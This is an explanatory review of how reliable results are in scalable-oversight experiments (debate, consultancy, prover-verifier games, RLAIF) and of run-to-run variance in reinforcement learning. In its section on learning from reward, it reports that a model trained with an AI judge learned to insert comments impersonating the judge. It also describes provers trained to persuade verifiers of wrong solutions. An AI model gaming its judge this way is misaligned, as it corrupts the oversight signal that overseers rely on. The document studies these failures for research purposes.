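# How reliable are empirical results in scalable oversight and multi-agent safety training?

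## What an oversight experiment measures and what can vary

Scalable oversight studies how a weaker human or model can supervise a more capable AI system. Language models learn much of their behaviour from scores that people or other models give to their answers, and these scores stop being useful when the scorer cannot tell a right answer from one that only looks right. Researchers have proposed several remedies, such as having two AIs debate in front of a judge, and have tested some of them on language models. The tests are expensive, so many use only a few training runs, a few combinations of models, or about a hundred questions. How far to trust a result depends on what the test measured and how much the result might change if the test were repeated.

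### Why the experimenters already know the answers

Oversight matters most where nobody can check the answer, but in those cases nobody can tell whether an oversight method worked. To get around this, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, used a design that Ajeya Cotra had proposed, called "sandwiching". The experimenter picks a task that the model does better than non-experts but worse than experts. Non-experts supervise the model without expert help, and experts grade the outcome at the end. Bowman and colleagues simplified the design by using an existing answer key instead of experts.

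Later work relies heavily on such answer keys. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, chose mathematics because the key let them observe a model's reward diverging from its true accuracy during training. They never used the key for training in their debate runs. They point out that if the tasks that matter had a key, developers would simply train on it. Applying results from checkable tasks to uncheckable ones therefore requires a further inference, which more experiments on mathematics cannot justify. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues also warn that a judge may find persuasive nonsense much harder to spot on subjective questions.

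An experimenter who has an answer key can measure how often the judge's verdict is right, or how often the trained model's own answers are right. The judge's accuracy can be misleading. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, imagine a judge who believes whatever the AI says. Current models usually pick the correct answer when left to choose (over 90% of the time in their check on school maths), so this judge would score very well without exercising any oversight. They prefer to measure how much better an AI does at persuading the judge when it argues for the truth than when it argues for a falsehood.

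### Four kinds of experiment

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a zero-sum game. Two AI players each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The proposal depends on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues leave it to experiments to test whether that holds in a given setting. Debate experiments differ in how the players get the answers they defend. Often the experimenter assigns one player the right answer and the other a wrong one. In the proposer and critic form, which *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses, the proposer offers its own solution and the critic may agree with it or attack it.

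In consultancy, the usual baseline, a single AI argues to the judge with no opponent, and half of the time the experimenter assigns it the wrong answer. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, meant this as a worst case of ordinary training on human feedback, and they doubled the consultant's length limits so that judges could get as much text per round as in a debate. Consultancy is still a weak baseline because, as Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues observe, a win for debate shows little more than that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half of the time. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, therefore add a comparison with a judge who answers alone.

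In a prover-verifier game, a prover learns to write solutions that a weaker verifier can check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trained a prover in two roles on grade-school maths problems. The prover earned reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the "helpful" role and with wrong solutions in the "sneaky" role. Each round began by retraining the verifier on solutions from earlier provers. Both players' training used the answer key, which makes the setting easier than one without labels. A recent variant, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), uses a separate model to solve the problems and trains a translator to turn that model's answer into a checkable proof.

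Adversarial training repeatedly finds inputs on which a model fails and trains the model on them. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) treats this as a min-max problem, in which the attacker makes the model's error as large as possible and training tries to reduce that worst-case error. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) applied the method to a classifier that flags story continuations in which someone gets hurt. People attacked the classifier, first unaided and later with software tools, and a program paraphrased the attacks that had already succeeded.

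### Learning from reward

Most of the training in these experiments is reinforcement learning. The model reads a problem and writes several answers, and something scores each one. The algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely and answers like the low-scoring ones less likely. This process repeats many times with further problems.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check produces the score. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name, gives a fixed reward for a verifiably correct answer and nothing otherwise. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses an AI judge. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) describes a direct version in which a language model rates each answer from 1 to 10 and the reward is computed from that rating. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues instead ask their judge for eight votes on whether a solution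 is correct. If six votes favour the solver, the solver receives 0.75 and, in a debate, the critic receives 0.25.

An AI judge makes mistakes, and a model can learn to exploit them during training. Judge hacking means winning the judge's approval this way without being right. In the RLAIF runs without a critic, the model began inserting comments in which it impersonated the judge, and by 60% of the way through training it did so almost every time. RLVR has no judge to fool but needs the answer key, so oversight experiments use it as an upper bound on performance.

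A training run's seed is the number that fixes its random choices. For example, a model may start with a geometry problem and happen to answer it correctly under one seed, but start with an algebra problem and get it wrong under another. Each update affects what the model writes next, so small early differences can grow.

A hyperparameter is a setting that the experimenter chooses and the model does not learn. One example is the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model during training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate to keep two-player training stable, so their debate and baseline runs differ in learning rate as well as in the presence of a critic.

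A code-level choice is an implementation detail that papers often leave out, such as how the program rescales rewards. Suppose the model writes eight answers to a hard problem, and the one right answer gets a reward of 1 while the rest get 0. Subtracting the average, so that rewards centre on zero, leaves the right answer with 0.875. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes this kind of normalisation for whole batches. Some programs also divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives the right answer 2.65. The version of the popular algorithm GRPO set out in *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this. On an easier problem with four right answers out of eight, each right answer gets 0.5 without the division and 1 with it. The division therefore raises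 the weight of a right answer on the hard problem from 1.75 to 2.65 times its weight on the easier one, and a reader may be unable to tell from the paper which method was used.

### Where a result can move

The most familiar source of variation is which questions the test happens to contain. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of reinforcement learning on a small budget, mentions a comparison whose ranking changed when the sample grew from 36 to 500. Sampled answers add noise too, because a language model picks its words partly at random and can solve a problem on one attempt and miss it on the next. According to *evalci* (2026), a software library for analysing such tests, two evaluations of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models.

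The judge can also change the result. When Kenton, Janzer and colleagues turned off their judge's reasoning and kept its replies under fifty words, debate protected the judge from hacking much less well. Prompts seem to have mattered less in that study. One version of the critic's prompt asked it to confirm correct solutions and another asked it to make the strongest case against them, but after training the critic nitpicked under both. If an experiment doesn't train the players, it can't train away the prompt's effect.

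Participants can differ so much in ability that one person noticeably changes a small study's average. Bowman and colleagues gave each of two tasks to five participants. On a set of specialised exam questions, one participant scored 84% without the model's help, while the other four averaged 57%. On a timed reading comprehension task, one scored 89% and the other four averaged 49%. They excluded both high scorers because the design requires supervisors who know less than the model. That choice is defensible, but including them would have raised the unaided averages to about 62% and 57%.

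The models and the tasks can also vary. A model pairing is a particular judge combined with particular players. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used one judge model and five player models on 100 questions, and call their experiment small and demonstrative. The dataset can also change the conclusion. Across nine tasks of 128 questions each, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found that debate beat a judge answering alone when the debaters could read an article hidden from the judge. On the other tasks, they found little or no advantage for debate.

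The last source of variation is the training run itself. Repeating it with a new seed produces a different model with a different score. Training is the most expensive part of the experiment to repeat. A study of untrained debaters avoids this problem, but it provides no evidence about training.

### A sample of what?

A standard deviation is roughly how far a typical score lies from the average. When the scores are final scores from the same training with different seeds, it is called the run-to-run standard deviation. A standard error applies the same idea to an average, describing how far that average would typically move in a fresh sample of the same size. Halving it takes four times the sample. When the sample is large, a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate. Over repeated studies, 95% of such intervals contain the true value. Power is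 the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. In a worked example in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a test needs about 969 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference between two models.

Interpreting these results requires knowing the unit of replication, which is the thing an experimenter must repeat to support a claim. Suppose an experimenter trains a model once, grades its answers to 10,000 different questions, and finds 75% correct. The standard error is 0.43 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 74.2% to 75.8%. This interval describes that one model precisely, but it doesn't measure how much scores vary between training runs. If the run-to-run standard deviation were two points (an invented figure), the next run could easily score 73% or 77%, and grading 100,000 answers would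 not reduce that variation. The measured gap between two equally good methods, with one run each, would then have a standard deviation of 2.8 points.

A milder form of the problem occurs within ordinary tests. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage tends to miss several of its questions together. Miller computed a standard error of 0.44 points when treating the questions as independent and 1.34 points when accounting for the grouping. Answers from one training run are grouped in the same way, because chance variation in that run affects all of them.

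| Claim | What the experimenter must repeat |
|---|---|
| This trained model beats that one on problems of this kind | Questions |
| Debate helps people judge correctly | Participants, as well as questions |
| Debate helps weaker models judge stronger ones | Model pairings and datasets |
| Training by debate gives better models than RLAIF | Training runs of both methods |

The debate study by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues shows how easy it is to analyse individual answers when the claim is about a training method. They had three baseline runs with different seeds, four debate runs with different word limits or prompts, and one RLVR run. They pooled the answers from around each run's peak and calculated a probability of 0.9987 that debate reaches a higher peak accuracy than the baseline, with a difference of about two points. They acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because several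 answers to one question are not independent. The small number of runs seems a larger problem, because the calculation describes only the seven models they trained, and the claim about debate as a method rests on four runs against three. They report that the debate runs varied about as much as the baseline seeds did, which is some reassurance, but a spread estimated from three or four runs is very uncertain.

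### Three questions about repeating a result

One check is whether someone with the original code, data and settings can reproduce the published numbers. A failure suggests a bug or an unrecorded choice. Outsiders cannot attempt this check on the study by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues because its dataset and training algorithm are proprietary.

A result found in one trained model may not recur when the training is run again. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) therefore separates claims about one particular trained model (an artifact) from claims about the procedure that produced it. The researchers trained the language model BERT 25 times, varying only the random starting weights and the order of the data. On most tasks, the original BERT scored within the range of the 25 new models. It scored higher than all of them on one task and lower than they did on a well-known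 reading test. Luck may explain part of these differences, but the exact original training data was unavailable and the researchers had changed some settings, so even this careful study could not fully separate the effects of a new run from those of a changed procedure.

When an experiment is repeated with a new model or task, several things usually change at once. Michael and colleagues found that debate helped human judges on a reading dataset where an earlier team had found no benefit. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), they attributed the difference to longer debates, a wider gap in knowledge between debaters and judge, and the judge's freedom to ask questions. Results with trained debaters have also differed. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues report that debate reduced judge hacking, but they cite concurrent work by Wells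 and colleagues, using a Qwen model and easier maths problems, in which accuracy rose while hacking got worse. They point to the easier problems, which the Qwen model had largely mastered before training, as the explanation. They may well be right, but the studies also used different models and allowed the players different amounts of reasoning, and running more seeds of either experiment would not show which difference was responsible.

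## Seeds, tuning and code in reinforcement learning on control tasks

Years before anyone trained language models to debate, researchers studied how much reinforcement learning results vary between runs. They used simulated robots and video games, which need little enough compute that a team can repeat the same training a hundred times. In a typical control task, a small neural network called the policy reads the position and speed of a simulated body's joints and chooses how hard to turn each one. HalfCheetah's body is a two-legged runner and Hopper's is a single leg, and both earn reward for moving forward. The return is the total reward from one attempt, or episode.

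### Ten identical runs in two groups

Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2017), in *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, trained policies ten times with identical settings, changing only the seed. They split the ten runs at random into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves (return against training time) in each group. For one popular algorithm, the two averages differed significantly on HalfCheetah (t-test, t = −9.09, p = 0.0016) but not on Hopper (p = 0.18). Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, report the same t and p for HalfCheetah. The two papers share several authors and almost certainly describe one result, so they should count as one piece of evidence.

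A t-test compares the gap between two averages with the variation inside each group. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if both groups came from the same source. Here both groups did come from the same source, so the significant result was a false positive. The exercise was meant to show that a researcher could have labelled one group "our method" and the other "baseline" and published the difference.

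The p-value is hard to interpret because, according to a footnote, the reported figures are averages of many t-tests taken throughout training. Another footnote pairs t = −0.13 with p = 0.23, although a single test with that t would give a p of about 0.9. Averaging explains the mismatch, because positive and negative t-values cancel out but p-values are never negative.

The meaning of those tests also depends on what each counted as one observation. For a different comparison, Islam and colleagues mention testing "sample rollouts", which are individual episodes. If they did the same here, they used the wrong unit of replication, and with enough episodes almost any two groups of policies will differ significantly.

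If each test instead compared five runs with five runs, it used the right unit, but averaging over the learning curve added little evidence because the points on the curve are not independent. The policy at iteration 1,001 is the policy at iteration 1,000 after one small update, so a run that is ahead at one point is usually still ahead at the next. Ten runs of 5,000 iterations each therefore provide only ten independent observations. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in only 126 ways, so a test that assumes nothing about the distribution of returns could not give a p-value below 1/126, or about 0.008. A p-value of 0.0016 requires either an assumption about that distribution or a unit smaller than the run.

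The p-value therefore deserves little weight, but other evidence supports the warning. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, counted each run as one observation and still got p = 0.031 from five runs each of two algorithms that perform equally well. At the usual threshold of 0.05, a valid test gives a false positive in one in twenty such comparisons. Selective reporting makes false positives more common. Henderson and colleagues found papers that averaged fewer than five runs or reported only the best few of a larger number, and Islam and colleagues point to published code that searches for the best seed.

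### Where the differences between runs come from

A seed controls several sources of randomness. In *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018) separated these sources for an algorithm learning the Atari game Breakout. They first removed all randomness, and five runs gave identical scores throughout training. They then let one source vary at a time, with five runs for each.

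Among the sources of randomness inside the algorithm, the network's starting weights produced the largest spread, with a standard deviation of 44% of the average final score. Random exploratory moves produced 17%, and the random choice of past experience to learn from produced 7%. Randomness in the game produced 38%, and the graphics processor alone produced 12%. A graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order each time, and because it rounds every sum, the last digits can differ. These tiny differences eventually change one of the policy's moves. The policy then encounters different situations and learns from different data, so the runs drift further apart.

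Fixing the seed does not guarantee an identical run. Even the fully deterministic program gave different learning curves on two machines with different graphics processors, operating systems and software libraries. The exact percentages are less certain than the general finding. With five runs and normally distributed scores, the 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation extends from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. Nagarajan and colleagues could not establish that starting weights caused more variation than exploration.

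In a much larger study, *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) ran two standard algorithms 100 times on each of 59 simulated-robot tasks. They measured the spread between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the scores, as a share of the range of possible or observed scores. For PPO, an algorithm also common in language-model training, this spread averaged about 29% on the tasks where PPO made progress. The spread was at most 5% in their tests of ordinary supervised learning, where a network learns from a fixed set of labelled examples.

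Only about 32% of the score distributions were consistent with a bell curve. On a task of swinging a pendulum upright, roughly 30% of the PPO runs failed completely. At that rate, three runs have a 34% chance of including no failures, and five runs have a 17% chance. A small study could therefore easily make the algorithm look both good and stable.

### One algorithm, several programs

Two programs can implement the same named algorithm and give very different results. Henderson and colleagues ran three public implementations of the TRPO algorithm with the same settings. On HalfCheetah, the average returns over five runs were 1,939, 834 and 205. The gap between the best and worst implementations is far larger than the standard errors, which ranged from 140 to 317. It is also larger than many of the improvements that papers claim for one algorithm over another.

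A setting that suits one algorithm can make another perform badly. In the same study, PPO and TRPO scored almost equally on Hopper with a small policy network, at 2,790 and 2,828. With a larger network, TRPO scored 2,909 and PPO scored 61. A researcher who had tested both algorithms only with the larger network, perhaps to keep the comparison fair, would have concluded that PPO hardly works. Henderson and colleagues suggest that the larger network needed a different learning rate or clipping limit.

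The comparison between PPO and TRPO is the most informative case. Both algorithms collect experience with the current policy and calculate the advantage A of each action, or how much better it turned out than the policy's average action in that situation. The ratio ρ is the action's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. Increasing the average of ρA makes good actions more likely. However, the advantages were measured against the old policy, so they become unreliable if the updated policy moves too far from it.

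TRPO (trust region policy optimisation) deals with this through an explicit limit. It maximises the average of ρA subject to the condition that the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, stays below a fixed value between the old policy and the new one. Enforcing the limit takes a lot of computation. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) drops the limit and changes the quantity it maximises to the average of

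min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A).

The clip function keeps ρ between the two bounds. With ε = 0.2, raising a good action's probability from 0.10 increases the objective only until the probability reaches 0.12.

Many researchers credited this clipping for PPO's better results. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, found nine other changes in the standard PPO program that the original paper mentioned only in passing or left out. They tested four of these thoroughly:

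- dividing rewards by a running estimate of their standard deviation
- lowering the learning rate as training proceeds
- giving the network specially scaled starting weights
- limiting how far the value network, which predicts future reward, can change its predictions in one update

They trained PPO with all 16 combinations of these four choices on two simulated robots, Humanoid and Walker2d. They ran each combination with five seeds and tuned its learning rate separately. The first three choices each had a large effect, and PPO reached its highest scores only with them.

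They then compared both algorithms with and without the code-level choices, training at least 80 agents for each average.

| Average return | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the code-level choices | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with them | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

The usual comparison is between the first and last rows, where PPO leads by 501, 470 and 220 points on the three tasks. Removing the code-level choices from PPO lowers its score by 557, 371 and 132 points, which is 111%, 79% and 60% of that lead. Adding them to TRPO raises its score by 259, 423 and 444 points, or 52%, 90% and 202% of the lead. The choices help the two algorithms by different amounts, so there is no single correct share, but they account for at least half of PPO's advantage on every task by either calculation.

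The comparison somewhat favours TRPO, because Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best combination of choices for TRPO and gave it an extra schedule, while PPO kept its standard set. After a similar search, their version of PPO without clipping scored 831 on Humanoid, about the same as ordinary PPO, but it scored 2,867 on Walker2d, where ordinary PPO scored 3,292. Clipping does not seem necessary for good results on these tasks, but it may still help on some.

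Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues extended this work to more than 50 choices in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020). They made every choice an option in one program and trained over 250,000 agents on five simulated robots. When they set all the choices at random, almost no agents learned, because at least one bad setting usually spoiled the run. So they started from a configuration that worked and varied one group of related choices at a time. They ran each configuration with only three seeds, but drew their conclusions from large numbers of configurations.

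Starting the last layer of the policy network with smaller weights, a detail that papers rarely mention, had one of the strongest effects. It raised performance on Humanoid by 66% with no other change. Rescaling the targets of the value network was crucial on HalfCheetah and Humanoid but did significant harm on Walker2d, so a researcher who tested it on only one robot could conclude either that it helps or that it hurts.

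Andrychowicz and colleagues also give PPO's central idea more credit than Engstrom and colleagues do. They ran every method in the same program and found that PPO's objective beat the alternatives on four of the five tasks and was among the best on the fifth. They did not include TRPO, so this doesn't contradict the earlier result. The alternatives that did worst had nothing to keep the new policy close to the old one. Together, the two studies suggest that limiting the size of updates matters, but that how the limit is imposed matters less than the surrounding code. The text *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) now treats the implementation as part of the algorithm.

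### Settings that work only on the seeds used to choose them

Researchers usually choose hyperparameters by trying several values and keeping the best. If they judge each value by one or two runs, they partly select for luck. Suppose, for example, that ten settings are equally good and the run-to-run standard deviation is two points. With one run each, the highest-scoring setting will on average score about three points above its true mean. Rerunning that setting with new seeds would remove that apparent gain.

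*Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu, 2023) measured this problem by tuning on one set of seeds and testing on another. One experiment used automatic methods to tune PPO on Acrobot, where the policy must swing up a two-jointed arm and a lower score is better. Settings chosen by a method called DEHB scored 70.6 on the tuning seed and 341.3 on new seeds. Settings chosen by random search worsened less, from 77.8 to 136.8. On a pendulum task with a different learning algorithm, settings chosen by a third tuning method went from 77.8 to 840.7.

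Tuning on more seeds improved test scores only some of the time. For random search on Acrobot, using three tuning seeds instead of one improved the test score from 136.8 to 98.8 (lower is better). For DEHB on the same task, ten tuning seeds gave a worse test score than one, at 464.8 against 341.3. Each method had a small budget, equivalent to ten full training runs, and Eimer and colleagues suggest that judging settings on several seeds makes the search harder. The test scores vary so much that some of the cases where more seeds did worse may be due to chance. The gap between scores on tuning seeds and scores on new seeds appears much more consistently.

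This is a problem for comparisons because a new method's published score often comes from the seeds its inventors tuned it on, while the baseline runs on fresh seeds with settings copied from an older paper. Unequal tuning effort has a similar effect. Eimer and colleagues used as a baseline one game-playing algorithm that its original developers had tuned with 810 runs, while their own tuning methods had at most 64. Those methods often did as well or better with the smaller budget, so the number of runs alone doesn't determine which side has the advantage, and readers also need to know how each side chose its settings.

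### Published rankings after a hundred reruns

These experiments show how a comparison can go wrong, and Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, checked how often published comparisons had. They focused on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games in which an algorithm learns from only two or three hours of play per game. Papers usually reported the median score across the games, averaged over three or five runs per game. Agarwal and colleagues reran five influential algorithms 100 times each, then repeatedly drew small sets from those runs to see how much the median could vary.

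The median scores changed enough with more runs to alter rankings. Published figures put an algorithm called OTR ahead of one called DER, but the larger sample suggests that DER may be better. Many researchers believed that 20 or 30 runs would settle such questions, but these medians required closer to 50 to 100. Two sets of 100 runs of the same algorithm could still differ by as much as 20%.

The median is also biased when there are few runs. For the algorithm SPR, the expected median changed by 0.03 between 5 runs and 100, on a scale where random play scores 0 and an average human scores 1. For comparison, SPR's average improvement over its main rival was 0.08. The bias varies in size and direction between algorithms, so it may not cancel out when two algorithms are compared.

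CURL, another of the five, had a higher published score than DER, but the two scores were calculated differently. CURL's developers used a rule based on the maximum evaluation score, while DER's score came from the end of training. A maximum over many noisy measurements is always at least as high as the final one, and it benefits an erratic algorithm more than a steady one. More runs would not have fixed the resulting error in ranking. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by CURL's rule, DER far exceeded CURL's published result.

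They found similar problems on other benchmarks. On a set of six simulated-robot tasks, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones their papers claimed to beat. On Procgen, a collection of 16 games, they estimated the probability that the supposedly better algorithm would outscore the other on a randomly chosen game. For several claimed improvements, this probability was only 50–70%, where 50% means no advantage. In one comparison it was 40–50%.

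This evidence weakens many of the original claims but doesn't prove them false. Two algorithms can differ even when their confidence intervals overlap, and Agarwal and colleagues recommend calculating an interval for the difference. Some gains also survived the reanalysis. The most direct evidence of error comes from reruns of only five algorithms on one benchmark, Atari 100k, which is especially noisy because learning time is so short.

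### What should carry over to language models

None of these studies trained a language model, so applying them to debate or prover-verifier training requires some inference. But the statistical lessons should apply almost unchanged, since they do not depend on what the network is learning. A claim about a training method needs repeated runs. Choosing the best seed, tuning and testing on the same runs, or comparing one method's peak with another's final score will mislead in any kind of training. The debate study by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues compared peak accuracies with each other, which avoids the mismatch that affected CURL but can still favour whichever method fluctuates more.

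As with control tasks, it is probably hard to identify what caused a result in language model training. Programs that train language models also rescale rewards, change the learning rate over time and limit the size of updates, and many use PPO or close relatives of it. If a debate experiment and its baseline differ in any of these, the result may partly reflect that difference. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues used a lower learning rate for their debate runs, and the control-task results suggest that the baseline should be tested at that rate too.

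Specific recommendations from control tasks are much less likely to transfer to language models. A language model reads text, so there are no joint angles to rescale, and its developers fixed the network's design before reinforcement learning began. Shrinking the last layer of a policy makes sense when the policy starts untrained, but it would damage what a pretrained model has already learned.

Pretraining probably also removes some of the variation. In the Breakout study, starting weights caused the largest spread of any factor inside the algorithm, but in most language-model experiments every run starts from the same pretrained weights. A pretrained model can usually solve some of the problems before reinforcement learning starts, so it should be less likely than a policy trained from scratch to go a whole run without finding any reward.

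There are two reasons not to rely on this too heavily. First, the Breakout runs that differed only in exploration or in processor rounding also shared their starting weights, and they still ended with standard deviations of 17% and 12%. Early differences can build up in language models too, and training two players together may make this worse, because each player's experience depends on how the other has changed. Second, runs that share a starting point can't show whether another pretrained model would respond differently to the same method.

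The gains in oversight experiments are also small, so even modest variation could matter. PPO's average spread of 29% on control tasks would correspond to 29 points on a test scored from 0 to 100. If language model training varied a tenth as much and scores followed a bell curve, the run-to-run standard deviation would be about 0.9 points, and the difference in average score between four runs and three others would have a standard error of about 0.7. A two-point gain like the one Kenton, Janzer and colleagues report for debate would then be fairly convincing. If training varied a third as much as it does on control tasks, the standard error would be about 2.2 points, and the same gain could easily be chance.

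## Run-to-run variation in reinforcement learning on language models

A two-point gain from debate training is less convincing the more language models' scores vary between repeats of the same training. Few teams have measured this variation, and most of those made only two or three runs. Their estimates range from a few tenths of a point to about five points. Part of that range comes from testing, because a single trained model can also get quite different scores on the same test.

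### One model, many scores

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) kept nine published models fixed and varied only how they tested them. They tested each model on three sets of maths problems with 20 seeds, each of which fixes the random choice of words in the model's answers. Two of the sets are small, so one more right answer raises the score by 3.3 points on AIME'24, which has 30 problems from an American competition, and by 2.5 points on AMC'23, which has 40.

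The reported standard deviation between seeds is 5 to 15 points. The upper figure is probably the gap between the best and worst runs, because random sampling of answers to 30 fixed problems can't produce a standard deviation above about 9 points. In the main results, the standard deviation is mostly between 3 and 8 points on AIME'24 and usually below 2 on MATH500, which has 500 problems.

Other details of the test also changed the scores:

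- The temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely words, made a difference of up to 15 points. A related cut-off called top-p made a difference of up to 8.
- Five computing clusters gave AIME'24 scores up to 8 points apart for one small model and up to 6 points apart for a larger one.
- Two testing programs agreed on one model, at 26.6%, but gave another model 22.2% and 17.7%.
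- Tight limits on answer length lowered scores, and so did leaving out the prompt format that a model had learned to expect.

Some of the hardware effect is probably due to chance. If each cluster's score was an average of ten runs, as elsewhere in the study, sampling noise alone would put the best and worst of five clusters about four points apart. I am more concerned that decoding settings could reverse results than that they add noise.

 

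Verma describes a 14-billion-parameter model that seemed to gain 16.7 points from training when it always picked the most likely next word. With its long-reasoning mode switched on, the gain became a loss of 23.6 points.

### Published gains under a common test

Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published models under one protocol, running the small tests ten times and the larger ones three times. Several of these models were trained with reinforcement learning starting from R1-Distill, a small model that had already learned to reason by imitating a larger one.

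| Average score (%) | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill, the starting model | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 | 21.3 | 85.1 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 | 22.7 | 84.1 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 | 24.7 | 84.2 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 | 24.0 | 86.6 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 27.0 | 87.9 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |

The gains of 10 to 15 points reported for the Open-RS models on some tests almost entirely disappeared when Hochlehnert and colleagues re-evaluated them. DeepScaleR's gain held up. FastCuRL gained 7.6 points on AIME'24 but less on AIME'25, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of overfitting to AIME'24.

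Their standard for a significant improvement is sometimes too strict. They point out that the improved averages lie within the range of single test runs of R1-Distill, but an average of ten runs is about three times as precise as one run. STILL-3's gain of 6.0 points on AIME'24 is about 2.6 standard errors, yet they group it with the models that did not improve significantly. They may still be right that its general ability did not improve significantly, since it gained less than two points on every other test. Repeating a test on the same 30 problems gives a better estimate of a model's performance on those problems but little evidence about its performance on others.

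Reinforcement learning improved models much more when they had not yet learned to reason. The Oat-Zero recipe raised a Qwen2.5-Math model's MATH500 score from 64.3% to 79.4%, a gain far too large to be test noise. But each result in these comparisons comes from one trained model, so even DeepScaleR's recipe might not work as well a second time.

### Spreads between training runs

When researchers retrain a model and test each version, the scores contain both kinds of noise. If the two are independent, their variances (squared standard deviations) add:

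observed variance = training variance + evaluation variance.

Most of the apparent variation between training runs can come from evaluation. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) trained a small model five times with GRPO, an algorithm that compares several answers to the same problem, and listed the problems that each version solved at most 10% of the time. With 32 answers per problem, the lists from two training runs had an overlap of 0.751, where 1 means identical lists. The lists from two tests of a single model had an overlap of 0.798. Retesting one model therefore produced about 81% as much disagreement as comparing two training runs.

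Several recent papers report repeated reinforcement learning runs. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, trained models on programming problems. *QLPO* (2026) and *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) cover reasoning and competition maths, and *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) covers school maths. *AdaC-GRPO* (2026) uses Sudoku puzzles shown as images, and in *WinDOM* (2026) models learn to locate items on a computer screen.

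Two other studies used different kinds of training. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) taught models to reason in Greek by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates written examples and receives no reward. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) trained a model without outside data.

| Study | Runs | Outcome | Spread, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reinforcement learning** | | | |
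| Zheng and colleagues, 32 billion parameters | 3 | Programming problems solved | SD of 0.5 or less |
| Zheng and colleagues, 7 billion parameters | 3 | Programming problems solved | SD of 0.7 to 1.0 |
| *QLPO* | 3 | Average of five tests | SD of 0.4 to 0.7 |
| *AdaC-GRPO* | 3 | Sudoku accuracy | SD of 0.3 |
| *WinDOM* | 3 | Screen items located | Range of 0.4 to 0.9 |
| *When Correct Solutions Repeat* | 3 | AIME accuracy, ordinary GRPO | SD of 0.6 |
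| *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* | 2 | School maths accuracy | Difference of 3.3 |
| Verma | – | Small-budget training | SD of about 5 |
| **Other training** | | | |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos, supervised | 3 | Greek reasoning test | SD of 4.4 |
| *On-Policy Self-Training* | 3 | Five measures, including an average | SD of 0.1 to 1.2 |
| **Testing only** | | | |
| Hochlehnert and colleagues, R1-Distill | 10 | AIME'24 accuracy | SD of 4.8 |
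| Hochlehnert and colleagues, R1-Distill | 3 | MATH500 accuracy | SD of 0.3 |

Most of the reinforcement learning figures are at or below one point, which is closer to the optimistic guess from the control-task evidence than to the pessimistic one. They probably understate the variation, because papers usually print such tables to show that their results are stable, and a team whose runs disagreed badly has less reason to publish. Verma's figure deserves less weight because the chapter that uses it puts it into a sample-size formula without listing the runs behind it.

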